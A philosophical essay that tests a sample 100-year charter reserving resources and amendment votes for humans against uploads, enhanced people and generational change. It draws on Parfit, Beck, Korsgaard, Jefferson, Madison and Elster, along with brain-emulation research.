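# Uploaded and Enhanced Humans: Does a Precommitment by Humanity Still Bind the Same Party?

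## Self-binding and the people it is meant to bind

A precommitment is a step someone takes now to stop themselves or their group from making a certain choice later. A person makes one by handing their car keys to a friend before a party, and a legislature makes one by writing a rule into a constitution and requiring a large majority to change it. Philosophers and economists also call this self-binding. Some people who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) think humanity should similarly settle in advance what minds that run on computers may own, decide or claim. This depends on two assumptions, that future humanity is the same party that made the commitment and that everyone knows who counts as human. Brain uploading, cognitive enhancement and merging with machines put both in doubt.

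### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear the song and live. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks to go free. When he hears the song and asks to be released, the crew add more rope and keep rowing. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

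Ulysses' plan to be tied to the mast makes sense because the person who makes it is the person it binds, and because Circe's warning that the Sirens' song impairs judgement gives him a specific reason to distrust his later self. Tying up somebody else would be plain coercion. Even tying himself up would be a mistake if the song didn't affect his judgement, since people usually know more later than they did earlier.

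Any precommitment involves four roles. Someone makes it, someone has to live under it, someone is protected by it, and someone has the power to end it by granting release. Ulysses fills the first three roles, and his crew holds the power of release.

Normally only the person who received a promise can release the one who gave it, so a borrower who promises to repay Anna is free if Anna forgives the debt. A promise to oneself therefore binds very little, because the same person can cancel it at any time. Ulysses avoids this problem by leaving the ropes to a crew who cannot hear the song. Humanity has no such crew, and whoever enforces a rule on all humans will probably be exposed to whatever the rule guards against. The roles are also more likely to be split between different people in a group, and Jon Elster, the social theorist who made Ulysses the stock example, later doubted that whole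 peoples bind themselves in the same sense as one person does.

### Why humanity might distrust its later judgement

The worry behind such proposals is that digital minds could gain control of wealth and government without an attack, through decisions that humans make freely. Companies may sell digital companions that people come to love, and some customers may prefer a companion who seems to want freedom over one built to serve. A court could recognise one sympathetic system as a legal person, and other rights would follow from the ruling. Software is easy to copy, so a group that starts with a few votes could soon have most of them. Each step might look fair at the time, but rights are hard to take back. On this view, the humans of today should make the binding commitment, because they still feel little of the sympathy and commercial pressure that could later sway them.

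For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built no later than 2040, the median respondent thought that within five years such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. This supports the worry about numbers, but respondents also expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare and support for full civil rights to remain limited. If they are right, later humans are more likely to give digital minds too little than too much, and a commitment that forbids generosity guards against the less likely mistake. This is weak evidence because, as Caviola and Saad warn, the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important. Still, Ulysses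 knew from Circe that the song would distort his judgement, whereas humanity has no such source to tell it whether its later sympathy for digital minds would be mistaken.

A defender can reply that one of these mistakes is much easier to undo than the other. Humans can later grant rights they withhold now, but they can hardly take control back from minds that already have it. This is a good argument for caution but a weaker one for a long lock, because the lock would stop people from granting those rights later.

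### The sample charter

Widely different cases are easier to compare when the same text is applied to all of them. The sample charter below is invented for that purpose, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. The parties to this charter are the 8 billion humans alive on the day of signing.
2. One tenth of all resources belongs to human beings.
3. Only human beings may vote on amendments to this charter.
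4. Digital minds may not hold any part of the reserved tenth and may not vote on amendments.
5. No one may amend this charter for 100 years.

The opening clause fixes who makes the commitment. It is a closed list, which nobody born later can join.

The reserve is a one-tenth share, so it grows with the economy. Split equally among the signatories, it gives each of them one part in 80 billion of everything. The charter does not restrict the other nine tenths, and digital minds may own as much of that as ordinary law allows.

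The voting rule is also narrow, covering only amendments to the charter, not ordinary elections. It is meant to protect the reserve. If digital minds could vote on amendments and came to outnumber humans, they could vote the reserve away once the 100 years were over.

The clause excluding digital minds causes the most trouble, though it may look redundant because the reserve and the votes already belong to human beings. The drafters would add it in case someone later argued that an AI system deserves to count as human.

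The bar on amendment holds the signatories to their commitment, as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast. It also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake in the wording for a century, by which time ordinary ageing would have killed nearly everyone who signed.

The four roles look like this when one sets the charter beside Ulysses:

| Role | Ulysses | Sample charter |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the commitment | Ulysses, before the song | The 8 billion humans alive at signing |
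| Lives under it | Ulysses, during the song | Everyone for the next 100 years, including people born later and digital minds |
| Gets the protection | Ulysses, who wants to reach home | "Human beings", at whatever date |
| Can grant release | The crew, once the ship has passed | Nobody for 100 years, then "human beings" by vote |

One individual occupies the first three rows only in the left-hand column. The charter also puts a burden on digital minds, who had no part in making it and get nothing from it. It relies on "human being" or an equivalent term in three of the four rows, but defines neither that term nor "digital mind". Drafters who had never met a borderline case would see little need to define either.

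### Who is a human being, and who is a digital mind

A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer. The term covers AI systems that were never human as well as uploads, which are running computer emulations of particular people's brains.

People have imagined two ways to turn a person into a digital mind. In scanning, technicians would chemically preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, image every slice, trace the cells and their connections, and run the result as a program. This would destroy the original brain. In gradual replacement, surgeons would swap a person's neurons a few at a time for artificial parts that do the same job, while the person goes on living and talking, until the whole brain is hardware. No single operation would look like a death, and it would be hard to name the day the patient became a digital mind.

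A merged person is a human whose attached or implanted machines do part of their thinking. Current implants do not do this. Neuralink, a brain-implant company, has implanted a 1,024-electrode device in the brains of people with quadriplegia, who use it to move a cursor. The device detects what they intend but does none of their thinking.

An enhanced person is a living human whose mental capacities have been raised well beyond the present human range. If her brain is still ordinary living tissue, as it may be, she is not a digital mind, even though the people who signed the precommitment might find her strange to be around.

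The upload is the awkward case for the charter. Suppose a signatory has her brain scanned and the emulation runs well. The upload remembers signing and has the signatory's habits, affections and opinions. Her friends call her by the old name, and she thinks of herself as a human being whose circumstances have changed. In one ordinary sense of "human being" she is right, so the charter gives her a share of the reserve and a vote. But she also runs on a computer, which plainly makes her a digital mind, so the charter takes both away. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and they noted that brain simulations with that capacity count.

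If "human being" meant a living organism of our species, the text would be consistent, because only one of its two terms would fit the upload. But the drafters did not choose that definition, and it may deprive a signatory of what she signed to protect. Whether the upload is the signatory depends on contested theories of personal identity. The wording is a problem even while those theories remain unsettled, since both terms, as people commonly use them, fit the upload.

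### How near uploading is

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or come close. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, which helps in judging announcements in this field. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain it models, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. In the charter's terms, only an emulation is a serious candidate for signatory.

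The most advanced work is on the fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, taken from a published wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain and joined to a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals to the model brain and commands back to the body. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust gathers on it, then walks on and eats.

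The researchers acknowledge that their simulated fly is simplified. Each neuron just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model steers these controllers through a small number of output neurons, while a real fly has over a thousand. Learning and plasticity (lasting change in the connections between neurons) are largely missing, so the simulated fly forms no memories of where it has been. Zanichelli and colleagues count full plasticity among the minimum requirements for an emulation, along with more detailed neurons and the brain's chemical signalling. The simulated fly does not meet these requirements, which Philip Shiu, who worked on the fly, helped draw up.

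Even genetically identical flies behave differently. One turns left more often, another prefers the light, and these habits last for days. A model that reproduces grooming and feeding, which every healthy fly does, has captured something about fruit flies in general. Nobody has yet shown that it captures anything specific to the fly whose brain was mapped, as an upload of a person would have to do for that person.

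A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the model fly. The largest piece that anyone has imaged finely enough to see individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains around 16,000 cells, and human checkers had fully corrected 104 of them in the original release. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

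The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that many neuroscientists think uploading a brain is beyond current technology and computing power. Computing power looks like the smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a program that already runs 86 billion simulated neurons, about as many as a person has, on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders had to estimate the connections from ordinary brain scans, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain. The larger obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record every neuron in a living human brain, so an upload would depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

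Stanford University launched a project on 2 November 2026 to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which is easy to mistake for an upload. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The scanners work from outside the skull, one type showing where activity occurs and the other when. In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the researchers write that nobody can yet predict in detail how a brain will respond, and that they hope to change this. They also hope the model will reach a finer resolution than the scans used to train it. Even if it does, it will be one model trained across many people to predict brain activity, so it will be a simulation in the sense above and not an upload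 of any volunteer. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported that as of 11 November the team had no volunteers and was still waiting for an ethics board to let it recruit.

There are few forecasts for uploads specifically. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of 50% that a digital mind of any kind will exist by 2050, and 65% by 2100. They thought brain simulations were the kind most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that machine-learning systems were most likely to come first. This is a reason to expect that people who draft a rule about "digital minds" will be thinking of AI systems and will cover uploads by accident.

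A better guide is a survey of 312 neuroscientists led by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University, which Gizmodo covered in *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead*. Respondents largely agreed that memories have a lasting physical basis, which uploading by scan requires, but not on what that basis is. The median respondent expected emulation of a tiny worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. These dates are guesses and could easily prove too late, since AI already does much of the neuron tracing and may speed up the rest of the research.

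If humans signed the sample charter in 2026, the bar on amendment would lift in 2126. The median forecast puts the first human upload just inside that locked period, and faster research would move it earlier. The drafters therefore could not count on being able to amend the wording when the first upload asks for her share. Whether the charter still does what they wanted would depend on whether the later party is the one that made the commitment, and whether the distinction between "human being" and "digital mind" still sorts people as the signatories intended. Both questions apply equally to enhanced and merged people and to ordinary descendants.

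## Parfit's Russian nobleman: a promise and a changed person

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case to explore what happens to a promise when a person changes deeply without any help from machines. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks his wife to promise that she will refuse her consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

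By middle age the nobleman has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Parfit thought she might reasonably refuse. She could think she has obligations to two different people, and that nothing her husband says now can excuse her for betraying the young man she married.

Parfit (1984) changed little when he retold the story in *Reasons and Persons*, but he had the young man call his future self "corrupted". That word makes it easier to side with the wife, and the argument ought to work without it. Suppose a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the estates away, and at fifty he becomes a socialist. The promise has the same form, but I suspect far fewer readers would want her to keep it. Anyone who uses the Russian case to defend a long commitment should check that they are not simply agreeing with the young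 man's politics.

### Clouded judgement and changed values

Parfit distinguishes the nobleman's case from the similar case of Ulysses at the mast. A smoker may ask a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The friend can later refuse without supposing that the smoker has become someone else, because addiction clouds his judgement. Extreme pain, stress or the Sirens can also cloud a person's judgement.

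Otherwise the usual rule on release holds, whatever the promise was about. Parfit compares this with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat, because he cannot make his first order permanent by telling them to ignore later ones.

The wife therefore has two possible grounds for refusing. One is that her husband's change of mind shows he can no longer judge soundly, which would put him in the position of Odysseus. The other is that the man asking for release is, in some sense, not the man to whom she gave her word. Parfit asks us to suppose that she does not doubt her husband's judgment and that she accepts the ordinary rule about waiving promises, which leaves only the second ground.

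### What makes someone the same person

Whether that makes sense depends on what personal identity is. Parfit distinguished two views in 1973. On the Simple View, identity is a deep further fact, separate from any facts about bodies, memories and character, and a future person must be either wholly you or wholly someone else. On the Complex View, identity just consists in bodily and psychological continuity, much as a nation's survival consists in continuities among its people and institutions. Those continuities come in degrees, even though the word "same" is all-or-nothing. Parfit thought little follows from that feature of the word. A mother and a remote cousin are both relatives, but the mother is a closer one. In 1984 he called the two positions Non-Reductionist and Reductionist.

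Parfit's main argument for the Complex View uses a long series of small changes. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, describes the version in which surgeons replace Parfit's cells, a few at a time, with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo. The first person in the series is almost exactly Parfit, and the last is like Garbo in body and mind. If the Simple View is right, then at some point replacing a few more cells ends one life and begins another, although nothing else significant happens there. Parfit found this unbelievable. On the Complex View, the question of whether the person is still Parfit has no answer in some of the middle cases, and anyone who knows which cells and memories have changed already knows everything there is to know. A defender of the Simple View can reply that a boundary may exist even if nobody could find it. That reply is consistent,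 but it doesn't help the wife decide whether her husband has crossed the boundary.

The Complex View relies on two relations, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. It varies in strength, and Parfit counts it as strong when there are at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of a given week when she was ten, but she is psychologically continuous with her ten-year-old self if on each day in between she was strongly connected to herself the day before.

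Of continuity and strong connectedness, only continuity could be what makes someone the same person over time. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, because a person can be strongly connected each day to herself the day before without being strongly connected to herself twenty years ago. But Parfit denied that continuity is the only thing worth caring about. Someone who knew that in two days she would remember nothing from before tomorrow would have good reason to be upset, even though her chain of memory would be unbroken.

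### How quickly the links run out

An invented example shows how much the two relations can differ. Suppose a woman has 10,000 direct links to herself yesterday, and that each decade she keeps 80% of her remaining links to the day she signed some agreement. She loses about 2,000 of those links in the first ten years, or roughly one every two days. Meanwhile she forms new memories and intentions, so on any given day she still has about 10,000 links to the day before, and the chain of daily links stays unbroken.

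| Years since signing | Links left if each decade keeps 80% | Links left if each decade keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 20 | 64% | 49% |
| 30 | 51% | 34% |
| 40 | 41% | 24% |
| 100 | 11% | 3% |

At the slower rate of loss, she falls below Parfit's threshold of one half a little after the thirtieth year. Even that estimate may be too long, since Parfit wrote that he was not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier, which in this model means keeping less than about 71% of the links each decade. Nobody knows how to count such links, and real lives do not lose them at a steady rate. Parfit remarked that old men can be closer to their childhood selves than to their youthful ones. The arithmetic still shows that a person can remain continuous with a signatory for a century, and so count as the same person, while sharing very little with her.

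### Binding your own later selves and helping someone else's

To connect these facts to promises, Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to give it less weight, and in extreme cases none. Many people already reason this way about family, and think they owe less to a distant cousin than to a sister. If an old promise is mine because I am connected to the person who made it, then a weak connection may leave me with a weak obligation.

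Change affects the two people in a promise differently, though. The person receiving the promise can guard against changes in herself by asking for the words "I shall help you, and all your later selves". I can certainly promise you that I will help other people, such as your children, so I can also promise you that I will help whoever you become. The person making the promise has no equally good wording. If he also promises on behalf of his later selves, others can fairly object that he can commit only his present self, just as he cannot commit his neighbour.

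A promise can even become harder to escape when the person who received it changes. Suppose you change much faster than I do. I may come to think that I owe the promised act to your earlier self, and that your present self has no authority to release me. Parfit compares this to a promise to help a man's children, made to the man before he died. The wife in the Russian case sees her promise this way.

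Parfit claimed only that the Complex View "supports" these conclusions, meaning that they are more plausible if it is true than if the Simple View is. It does not entail them, so someone could accept everything he says about identity and still hold that promises bind for life. In 1984 he also considered the extreme claim that, if the Complex View is true, past commitments never bind anyone. He thought a person could defend this claim or, equally well, its denial.

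Parfit also answered the worry that people would invent new selves whenever it suited them. A man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning is insincere, and others can more plausibly reply that he did it. The wife, by contrast, did not choose her belief about her husband for convenience.

### Beck's objection

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) accepted for the sake of argument that people can bind only themselves and that only the person who received a promise can waive it. He then showed that the two principles conflict in Parfit's example. The wife relies on the second when she says that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from her promise to the young man. But if the husband is now a different self, the young man broke the first principle by signing the document, because he gave away an inheritance that would come to someone else. Parfit would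 be inconsistent if he treated the older man as a different self only for the purpose of waiving the promise.

The young Russian's promise differs from ordinary disinheritance because he does not yet own the land. A farmer who leaves his farm to the village takes nothing from his son, because the farm belongs to the farmer. On Beck's reading, the young Russian's ideals fade before he inherits, so the land's first owner after the older generation is his later self. If he had inherited the land while he was still a socialist, he could have given it away without any promise.

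This objection applies directly to the sample charter. The signatories reserve a tenth of all resources at every future date, but in 2100 much of that tenth will be things that people made after the signing and the signatories never owned. Like the young Russian, the signatories are disposing of an estate that will first belong to somebody else.

Beck's other complaint was that Parfit forgot about the wife. If some twenty years have turned the husband into a new self, they have presumably changed her too, and then she is no longer bound by the young woman's promise. If neither has changed completely, she keeps part of her obligation, but he also keeps part of his power to waive it. In the 80% example, each would have 64% of the original links, and there is no known way to weigh 64% of a duty against 64% of a power to cancel it. Beck thought no one could tell whether the two would offset each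 other.

He added a complication that matters for anyone drafting a long agreement. Marriage vows end at death, so if losing his ideals counts as the young man's death, she is now his widow. The document requires the consent of his wife, and no one is left who can give it. The charter has a similar weakness, since after 100 years it allows amendment only by a vote of "human beings". If people by then disagree about who counts as human, they will also disagree about who can amend it.

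### Three ways to keep the promise alive

Parfit himself raised one reply. He wrote that it perhaps makes sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, and if so, a later self could inherit an earlier self's. But he also noted that most of us think our promises don't bind our children. The idea is more convincing when something valuable passes along with the duty. If a son takes over his mother's shop, it seems fair that he also takes over her debts to suppliers. A later self likewise takes over a great deal from an earlier one, including money, skills and reputation.

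But people can inherit claims as well as debts. If Anna's daughter inherits a loan owed to Anna, she can forgive it, as Anna could have. On this model, the middle-aged Russian inherits the young man's power to release his wife from her promise. Likewise, if later humans inherit the signatories' obligations under the charter, it is hard to see why they should not also inherit the signatories' power to end them.

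A more ambitious reply is that promises attach to whole lives. Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, describes a failing artist who is about to throw himself off a bridge when a wealthy investor stops him and offers to make his career. In exchange, the artist promises to help if the investor is ever in need. Years later the artist is rich and admired, and the investor, ruined and living on the streets, asks him for help. Both men have changed so much that Parfit's reasoning weakens both the artist's obligation and the investor's claim, yet almost anyone would think it disgraceful for the artist to refuse. Gratitude may explain some of this reaction, since the artist would owe his rescuer something even without the promise. But Palmer is right that people ask for promises precisely because they expect each other to change.

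In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard offers a reason to treat a life as one unit even if Parfit is right about the underlying facts: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." You have one body, and if the two halves of your brain sent it contradictory orders, you would get nothing done, so the parts of you have to settle on a single decision. The same holds over time, because careers, friendships and most other things people care about take years, and to pursue them you have to identify with the person who will finish them.

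Korsgaard also thinks it matters where a change comes from. Philosophers' stories about mad surgeons disturb us partly because someone else makes the change. A person who chooses to overcome her cowardice, even by surgery or medication, can become very different and remain herself. This distinction seems more useful than counting psychological links, but the Russian fits neither case well, because nobody operated on him and he did not set out to become a cynic. If he is responsible for how his outlook changed in response to experience, then he is the same agent on her account.

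Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, replies that Korsgaard's argument from projects proves less than she wants. A worthwhile project may take a few weeks and a real friendship may last a few months, so the need to act does not show that anyone is a single agent for a whole lifetime. He also thinks that beliefs about identity can properly affect what people decide to do. His example is the young Russian, who plans around the prospect that his future self will be alien to him. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, because a plan that takes a century needs an agent who lasts that long, and making the plan does not create one.

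If Korsgaard and Palmer are nevertheless right, the husband is the same man to whom the wife made her promise, nothing clouds his judgement, and he can release her. The unity that keeps people bound by their old promises also lets them waive promises made to them. That works well in ordinary life, but it doesn't help someone who wants a commitment that his later self cannot undo.

The remaining reply sets identity aside. Executors carry out a dead woman's will because she had the right to dispose of her property, whether or not she still exists. Perhaps the wife should honour the young man's wishes for the same reason. But a living person can rewrite her will whenever she likes, and it becomes final only because she dies, so the wife can treat the document as a will only if she already believes that the young man no longer exists.

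Advance directives, in which people set down how doctors should treat them if they lose the capacity to decide, are a closer parallel because the patient is still alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term "precedent autonomy" for following such an earlier decision. Philosophers disagree about whether that decision should prevail when a patient with dementia now seems content with a life she once said she would refuse. A directive takes effect when the patient cannot decide for herself, whereas the Russian can still decide and wants to keep his land.

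The will suggests a more modest charter, in which the signatories put part of what they own on the day of signing into a trust for human beings. Beck could hardly complain that they were giving away someone else's property. But they would have much less to reserve, and they would have no similar claim over the votes of people not yet born.

### A promise humanity makes to itself

In the Russian story the husband and wife are different people, so he can ask her to release him and she can refuse. Under the charter, humanity both gives the promise and receives it. Hobbes thought such a promise worthless: "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab discusses a way round this proposed by the philosopher Paul Schofield. People's interests and aims change over time, and someone may owe a duty to herself as she was or will be. She cannot cancel it now because she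 no longer has, or does not yet have, the point of view from which she could.

For the charter, this would mean that the humans of 2080 owe their obedience to the humans of 2026, who alone could formally release them. Schaab objects that a past self could waive such a duty only before there was anyone for it to bind, and he doubts that this would count as a waiver, though it might stop the duty from ever binding anyone. Once the humans of 2080 are bound, then, it is too late for the humans of 2026 to release them. The charter's drafters might welcome that, since they want a rule that nobody can cancel for a century. But the same change that leaves the signatories of 2026 unable to release anyone also weakens the duty. Someone who signs at thirty might still be there when the bar lifts, perhaps because she has been uploaded. In the 80% example, she would have 11% of her original links. If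 her obligation has shrunk in proportion, which is a stronger claim than Parfit made, she is under about a tenth of the duty she took on.

Parfit imagined people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological links reach back only a few centuries. One of them might truthfully say that he once explored the Himalayas, but his listeners could not assume that he remembered it or had anything in common with the explorer. The same could become true of an uploaded or enhanced human who says "I signed the charter."

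People will change at different speeds, and the charter would bind most strongly those who had changed least. Suppose that after ten years Mara still has 80% of her links to the day of signing and Tom has only 10%. Mara's obligation to Tom is nearly intact, while his obligation to her has almost gone. If she thinks of hers as owed to the Tom who signed, the present Tom cannot release her from it.

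Better drafting could repair part of this. Parfit's asymmetry means the signatories can extend the charter's benefits by reserving the tenth for themselves "and all their later selves". They cannot so easily extend its burdens, such as the 100-year bar on amendment. The repair is also limited because the signatories are promising one another. If they all change together, their later selves will have a claim to the reserve only against other later selves, whose duty to respect it will also have weakened.

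Defenders of the charter could return to the Odysseus case and argue that later humans will be the same party with clouded judgement. This argument doesn't depend on the idea of later selves, but it requires a warning as specific as Circe's, and a mere change of values is not such a warning. If defenders argue instead that later humans will be different people, they can explain why those people cannot grant release from the promise, but they lose much of the reason to think that it binds those people.

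Schaab argues that a duty can bind someone even though she has the power to waive it, and that waiving it may be harder than it looks. He cites Yuliya Kanygina's contrast between a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado and a leading scientist who does the same after careful thought. On Kanygina's account, only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. A charter based on this idea would drop the 100-year bar and allow amendment at any time, but only after, say, three votes spread over fifteen years. That would stop a sudden enthusiasm or a well-funded campaign, but not a settled change of values. The middle-aged Russian, asked three times over fifteen years, would probably give the same answer each time.

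## Constitutions and treaties: a people whose members change

Parfit thought that nations, like people, survive to a greater or lesser degree. For example, within twenty years of the Norman Conquest of 1066, William of Normandy had replaced almost all the great English landowners with his own followers, and French had become the language of the court. But the peasants stayed where they were, the shires kept their courts, and William claimed the throne as the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor. Someone who knows all this has nothing left to find out about whether the England of 1086 was the same nation as the England of 1065.

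A creditor of King Edward would still have wanted to know whether the debt was owed. Lawyers can often answer that without settling whether England is the same nation. They ask whether William is Edward's successor, meaning a later person or group that takes over an earlier one's rights and duties, whether or not the two are identical. Defenders of the sample charter need an answer of this kind, because through ordinary ageing and death, new people will replace nearly every signatory before the bar on amendment lifts.

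### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that the replacement of a nation's members ends its commitments, and he tried to calculate when. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He began from the principle that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", a legal term for the right to use something and take its produce without owning it. If a man could burden his land with debts of any length, he argued, he could use up its produce for generations to come, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

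To find the limit, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. They may borrow for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at 54. Real populations change daily, so he then looked for the date by which a majority of the adults who had made a contract would be dead. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with that many births every year. It would have 617,703 members at any time, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years.

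Jefferson argued that not even the whole nation assembled could extend a debt beyond that term. If Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest took the entire income from French land, the French of 1789 would still not have to hand their country to the Genoese, because they held the soil from nature and not from their grandparents. He applied the same reasoning to constitutions and laws. A generation could keep its constitution in force "till it ceased to be itself, and no longer", and anyone who enforced it after 19 years was using force without right. He compared successive generations to independent nations, with no court above them.

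His principle is not fully met even within the 19 years. A man who turns 21 a year after the vote spends the next 18 years under laws he had no say in. If the population stays level, half of all adults will be in his position by the end of the term. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, answers a version of this complaint by saying that elections held every four or five years have the same fault on a smaller scale. That is fair, but accepting it means accepting that a group can bind some people who never agreed, and the dispute is then about how many and for how long.

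By Jefferson's figures, a charter signed in 2026 would lapse in 2045. People live longer now, and a typical adult of about 40 can expect nearly 40 more years. A modern version of his term would therefore be somewhat under 40 years, still well short of the charter's 100.

Jefferson also answered the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike. He wrote that repeal is difficult because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a law that expires by itself leaves people freer than one they have to repeal. The charter denies later generations even the power of repeal for its first century.

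### Madison's account between the living and the dead

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, and some of his objections were practical. A government that expired on a fixed date would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might have no government for a time. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over the new rules.

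Madison also attacked Jefferson's premise that the earth belongs to the living. If the earth is nature's gift to them, he argued, their title covers only the earth in its natural state. Much of what they inherit consists of improvements made by the dead, and they cannot fairly take these and refuse the conditions attached. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. Madison gave the example of the cost of repelling an invader, and he thought the existing debt of the United States had perhaps been incurred mainly for posterity. He thought justice requires only that the dead not charge the living more than they advanced to them.

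This partly answers Beck's complaint that the young Russian gave away an estate that would first belong to someone else. The charter's signatories will leave behind farms, laboratories and power stations, and by Madison's reasoning they may attach a charge to what they leave. It is less clear that the charge should be a tenth of everything. If the economy grew by 3% a year, it would be about 19 times as large after a century, and a tenth of it would be worth nearly twice everything that existed at the signing. A defender of the charge can fairly say that this growth comes partly from what the signatories left, but it also comes from a hundred years of work by other people, and perhaps by digital minds who receive nothing from the reserve.

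Madison's other argument was about consent. Majority rule, he wrote, rests on an earlier agreement rather than a law of nature, and in strict theory that agreement had to be unanimous. People who come of age later have never joined it, so either they must all expressly accept it or their silence must count as assent. Jefferson's calculation relies on majority rule, so it also depends on tacit assent.

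But silence is evidence of assent only if speaking up could have made a difference. Under the charter, nobody can amend anything for 100 years, and digital minds cannot vote on amendments even after that. Madison's argument therefore supports a constitution that lasts until people change it, but gives little support to one they are forbidden to change. Tremmel calls the first kind "endurance-by-default" and the second "perpetual". He cites the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who examined 735 past and present constitutions and found that about 28% had at least one unamendable clause, but none was unamendable as a whole. The charter's bar on amendment is temporary, but it applies to the whole document while it lasts.

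The US Constitution set a discouraging precedent for a timed lock. Article V, which Tremmel reproduces, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that affected two clauses, one of which stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. The framers thus protected a bargain for about twenty years at the expense of people who had no part in making it. Congress's ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed.

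Tremmel recommends a commission that meets at fixed intervals to propose constitutional reforms, so that each generation has a turn. A charter with such a commission every twenty years would be somewhat less firm, but its drafters would have better grounds to say that people who left it unchanged had accepted it.

### Do peoples bind themselves, or one another?

Jefferson and Madison agreed that a nation can bind itself for at least a few years. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) found an early form of the idea in Spinoza, who thought kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell their judges to disregard any later royal command that breaks established law. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster suggested that periodic elections could be seen as the electorate's way of binding itself against its own impulsiveness. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) quotes Elster's later rejection of that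 suggestion: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind."

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster partly credited this change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster considered the remark extreme but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. One of his examples is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The assembly remembered that Louis XVI had massed soldiers around Versailles two years earlier. The king had no part in making the rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself.

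Elster's other example is closer to the charter. Suppose 51% of a constitutional assembly favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority in the country. They write those rights into the constitution and require a 67% vote to remove them. They have restrained their opponents and successors without giving up anything they wanted. The charter's signatories hold all the votes today and may likewise expect to be outnumbered later, by digital minds. They are binding themselves to the extent that they distrust their own future sympathies, but to the extent that they fear how digital minds or their own grandchildren would vote, they are binding others, as Seip described.

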